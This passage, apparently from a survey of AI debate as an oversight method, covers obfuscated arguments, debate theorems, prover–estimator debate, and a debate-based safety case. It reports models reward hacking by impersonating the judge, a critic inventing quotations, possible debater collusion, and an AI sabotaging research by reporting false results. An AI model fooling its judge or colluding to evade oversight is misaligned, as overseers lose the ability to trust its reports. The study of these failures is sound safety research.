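Disagreement isn't always enough either, because the honest debater also has to locate the error. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half contains it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which the honest debater knows that the opponent's conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano had run debates between people on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they studied.

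Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking a number X and claiming that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but identifying which one would require finding the factors, which is extremely hard.

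The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that one of its steps must be wrong without identifying it, so the two sides look almost the same to the judge. If a dishonest argument has 100 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks one step at random will find the flaw only 1% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that the primality test is much easier to check than the search for factors. Their physics arguments are harder to dismiss. The dishonest debater builds one by adding many plausible subclaims. Each would be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being false. With enough subclaims, some of those supporting the wrong answer are almost certainly false, but nobody knows which.

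They conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Some honest arguments are neither. In the honest arguments they wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the right side.

### What the theorems guarantee

In the original theory of debate, the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that honesty can win with little more computing than it would take to solve the problem, even if the opponent has unlimited computing. The amount of human judgement needed stays fixed, however long the argument.

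In the simplest version of debate, one debater writes out its full reasoning, the other points to a step that doesn't follow, and a person checks that step. For a long contract drafted by an AI, the person might read only a few sentences. The protocol must be complete, meaning that an honest debater defending a true claim wins more than half the time against any opponent, and sound, meaning that an honest debater attacking a false claim does too.

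The main assumption is that the honest debater can write its reasoning as steps that a person could check. This fails when a model knows the answer through a shortcut that can't be translated into a manageable number of such steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument people can judge may be far too long to write out, even when the version an AI can judge is short. The debaters then have to break the problem into subproblems and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the danger as an easy strategy for the dishonest debater that leaves the honest one with a much harder problem.

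The theorem defines a right answer as one that careful human judgement would endorse, so if all human judges share a misconception, the protocol reproduces it. The theorem also proves only that a winning honest strategy exists, not that training will find one. After training, users trust the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw, so they will trust a flawed answer if neither debater can see the flaw.

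In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that if a circuit with s components can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a million components, that is 23 bits. The result assumes that the debaters play well, so it doesn't address errors that both debaters share.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as an answer to obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim but never has to find the flaw in the argument. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

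In the RSA-2048 example, an honest estimator could give each of the two statements about X an even chance of being true. The dishonest prover's conclusion requires both to be true, so it looks unlikely. To defend it, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which requires knowing where the factors are.

In prover–estimator debate, an honest debater can win using about as much computing as its opponent if the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument whose 100 steps must all hold isn't stable, because if the estimator gives each step a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. The protocol makes it harder to win with an obfuscated lie, but it may also reject true claims whose only known arguments are long and fragile.

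### Training against a judge that can be fooled

In most experiments with judges, researchers prompt models to debate but don't train them to win. Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, which gives a model many chances to learn what fools the judge. If the model's reward keeps rising while its work gets worse, it is reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used maths problems to train a model roughly as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In one version the judge saw only the model's solution, and in the other it also saw a critique by a copy of the model that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

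Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. A model trained on the right answers reached 77.3%. The stable accuracy matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

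Early in this training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. That supports the argument that rewards for winning can overcome the agreeableness seen in cooperative debate. But the critic became too combative. It quibbled over wording and wrote in capitals, and against a weakened judge it invented quotations. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every round by writing at length.

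In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend a critic that lies. They compare it to a defence lawyer, whose job is to make the strongest case whatever the truth. Developers keep only the first debater's opening answer, so the critic's honesty matters only insofar as it affects that answer. Elasky and colleagues add that accepting a wrong solution reinforces bad reasoning in a model, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

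This is a good reply to anyone who expects every debate to end in the truth. But the critic still has to give the judge a useful signal, and the 150-word limit that kept it under control may also stop it from explaining a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it learned slowly.

The research group Arcadia Alignment tested how much the contest itself contributes. For each question, it generated many solutions and critiques and picked those that did best with a weak judge, as an easier substitute for training. On coding problems, picking solutions this way without a critic made them more successful with the judge but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this problem, but selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. The main experiment had only 28 questions, so the group can't rule out a small benefit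 from selecting critiques.

Debate also works only if both systems are trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that two systems that already have bad goals could agree to fool the judge. They propose starting with models that don't yet collude and training them so that neither has a reason to start.

### A safety case based on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out what developers would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the research by reporting false results. The safety case rests on four claims: the system has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means being mostly honest, the system stays honest once it is in use, and its work can tolerate occasional mistakes.

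The experiments bear mainly on the second claim. Evidence that judges are more accurate after debate supports it, while obfuscated arguments and judges who share the debaters' blind spots count against it. Elasky and colleagues point out that the case for debate also assumes that training reaches the right strategy and that the system explores enough different behaviour to find it. Their experiments with prompted models test only whether debate gives the judge a more accurate signal.

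The pattern of errors matters most for the fourth claim. If a research system is wrong on a random 1% of its tasks, later experiments will probably expose most of the mistakes before they do much harm. But if the errors are all on one kind of task, such as testing whether a new model hides its goals, and the critic and judge make the same mistake, the company will get the same wrong result each time it repeats the test.
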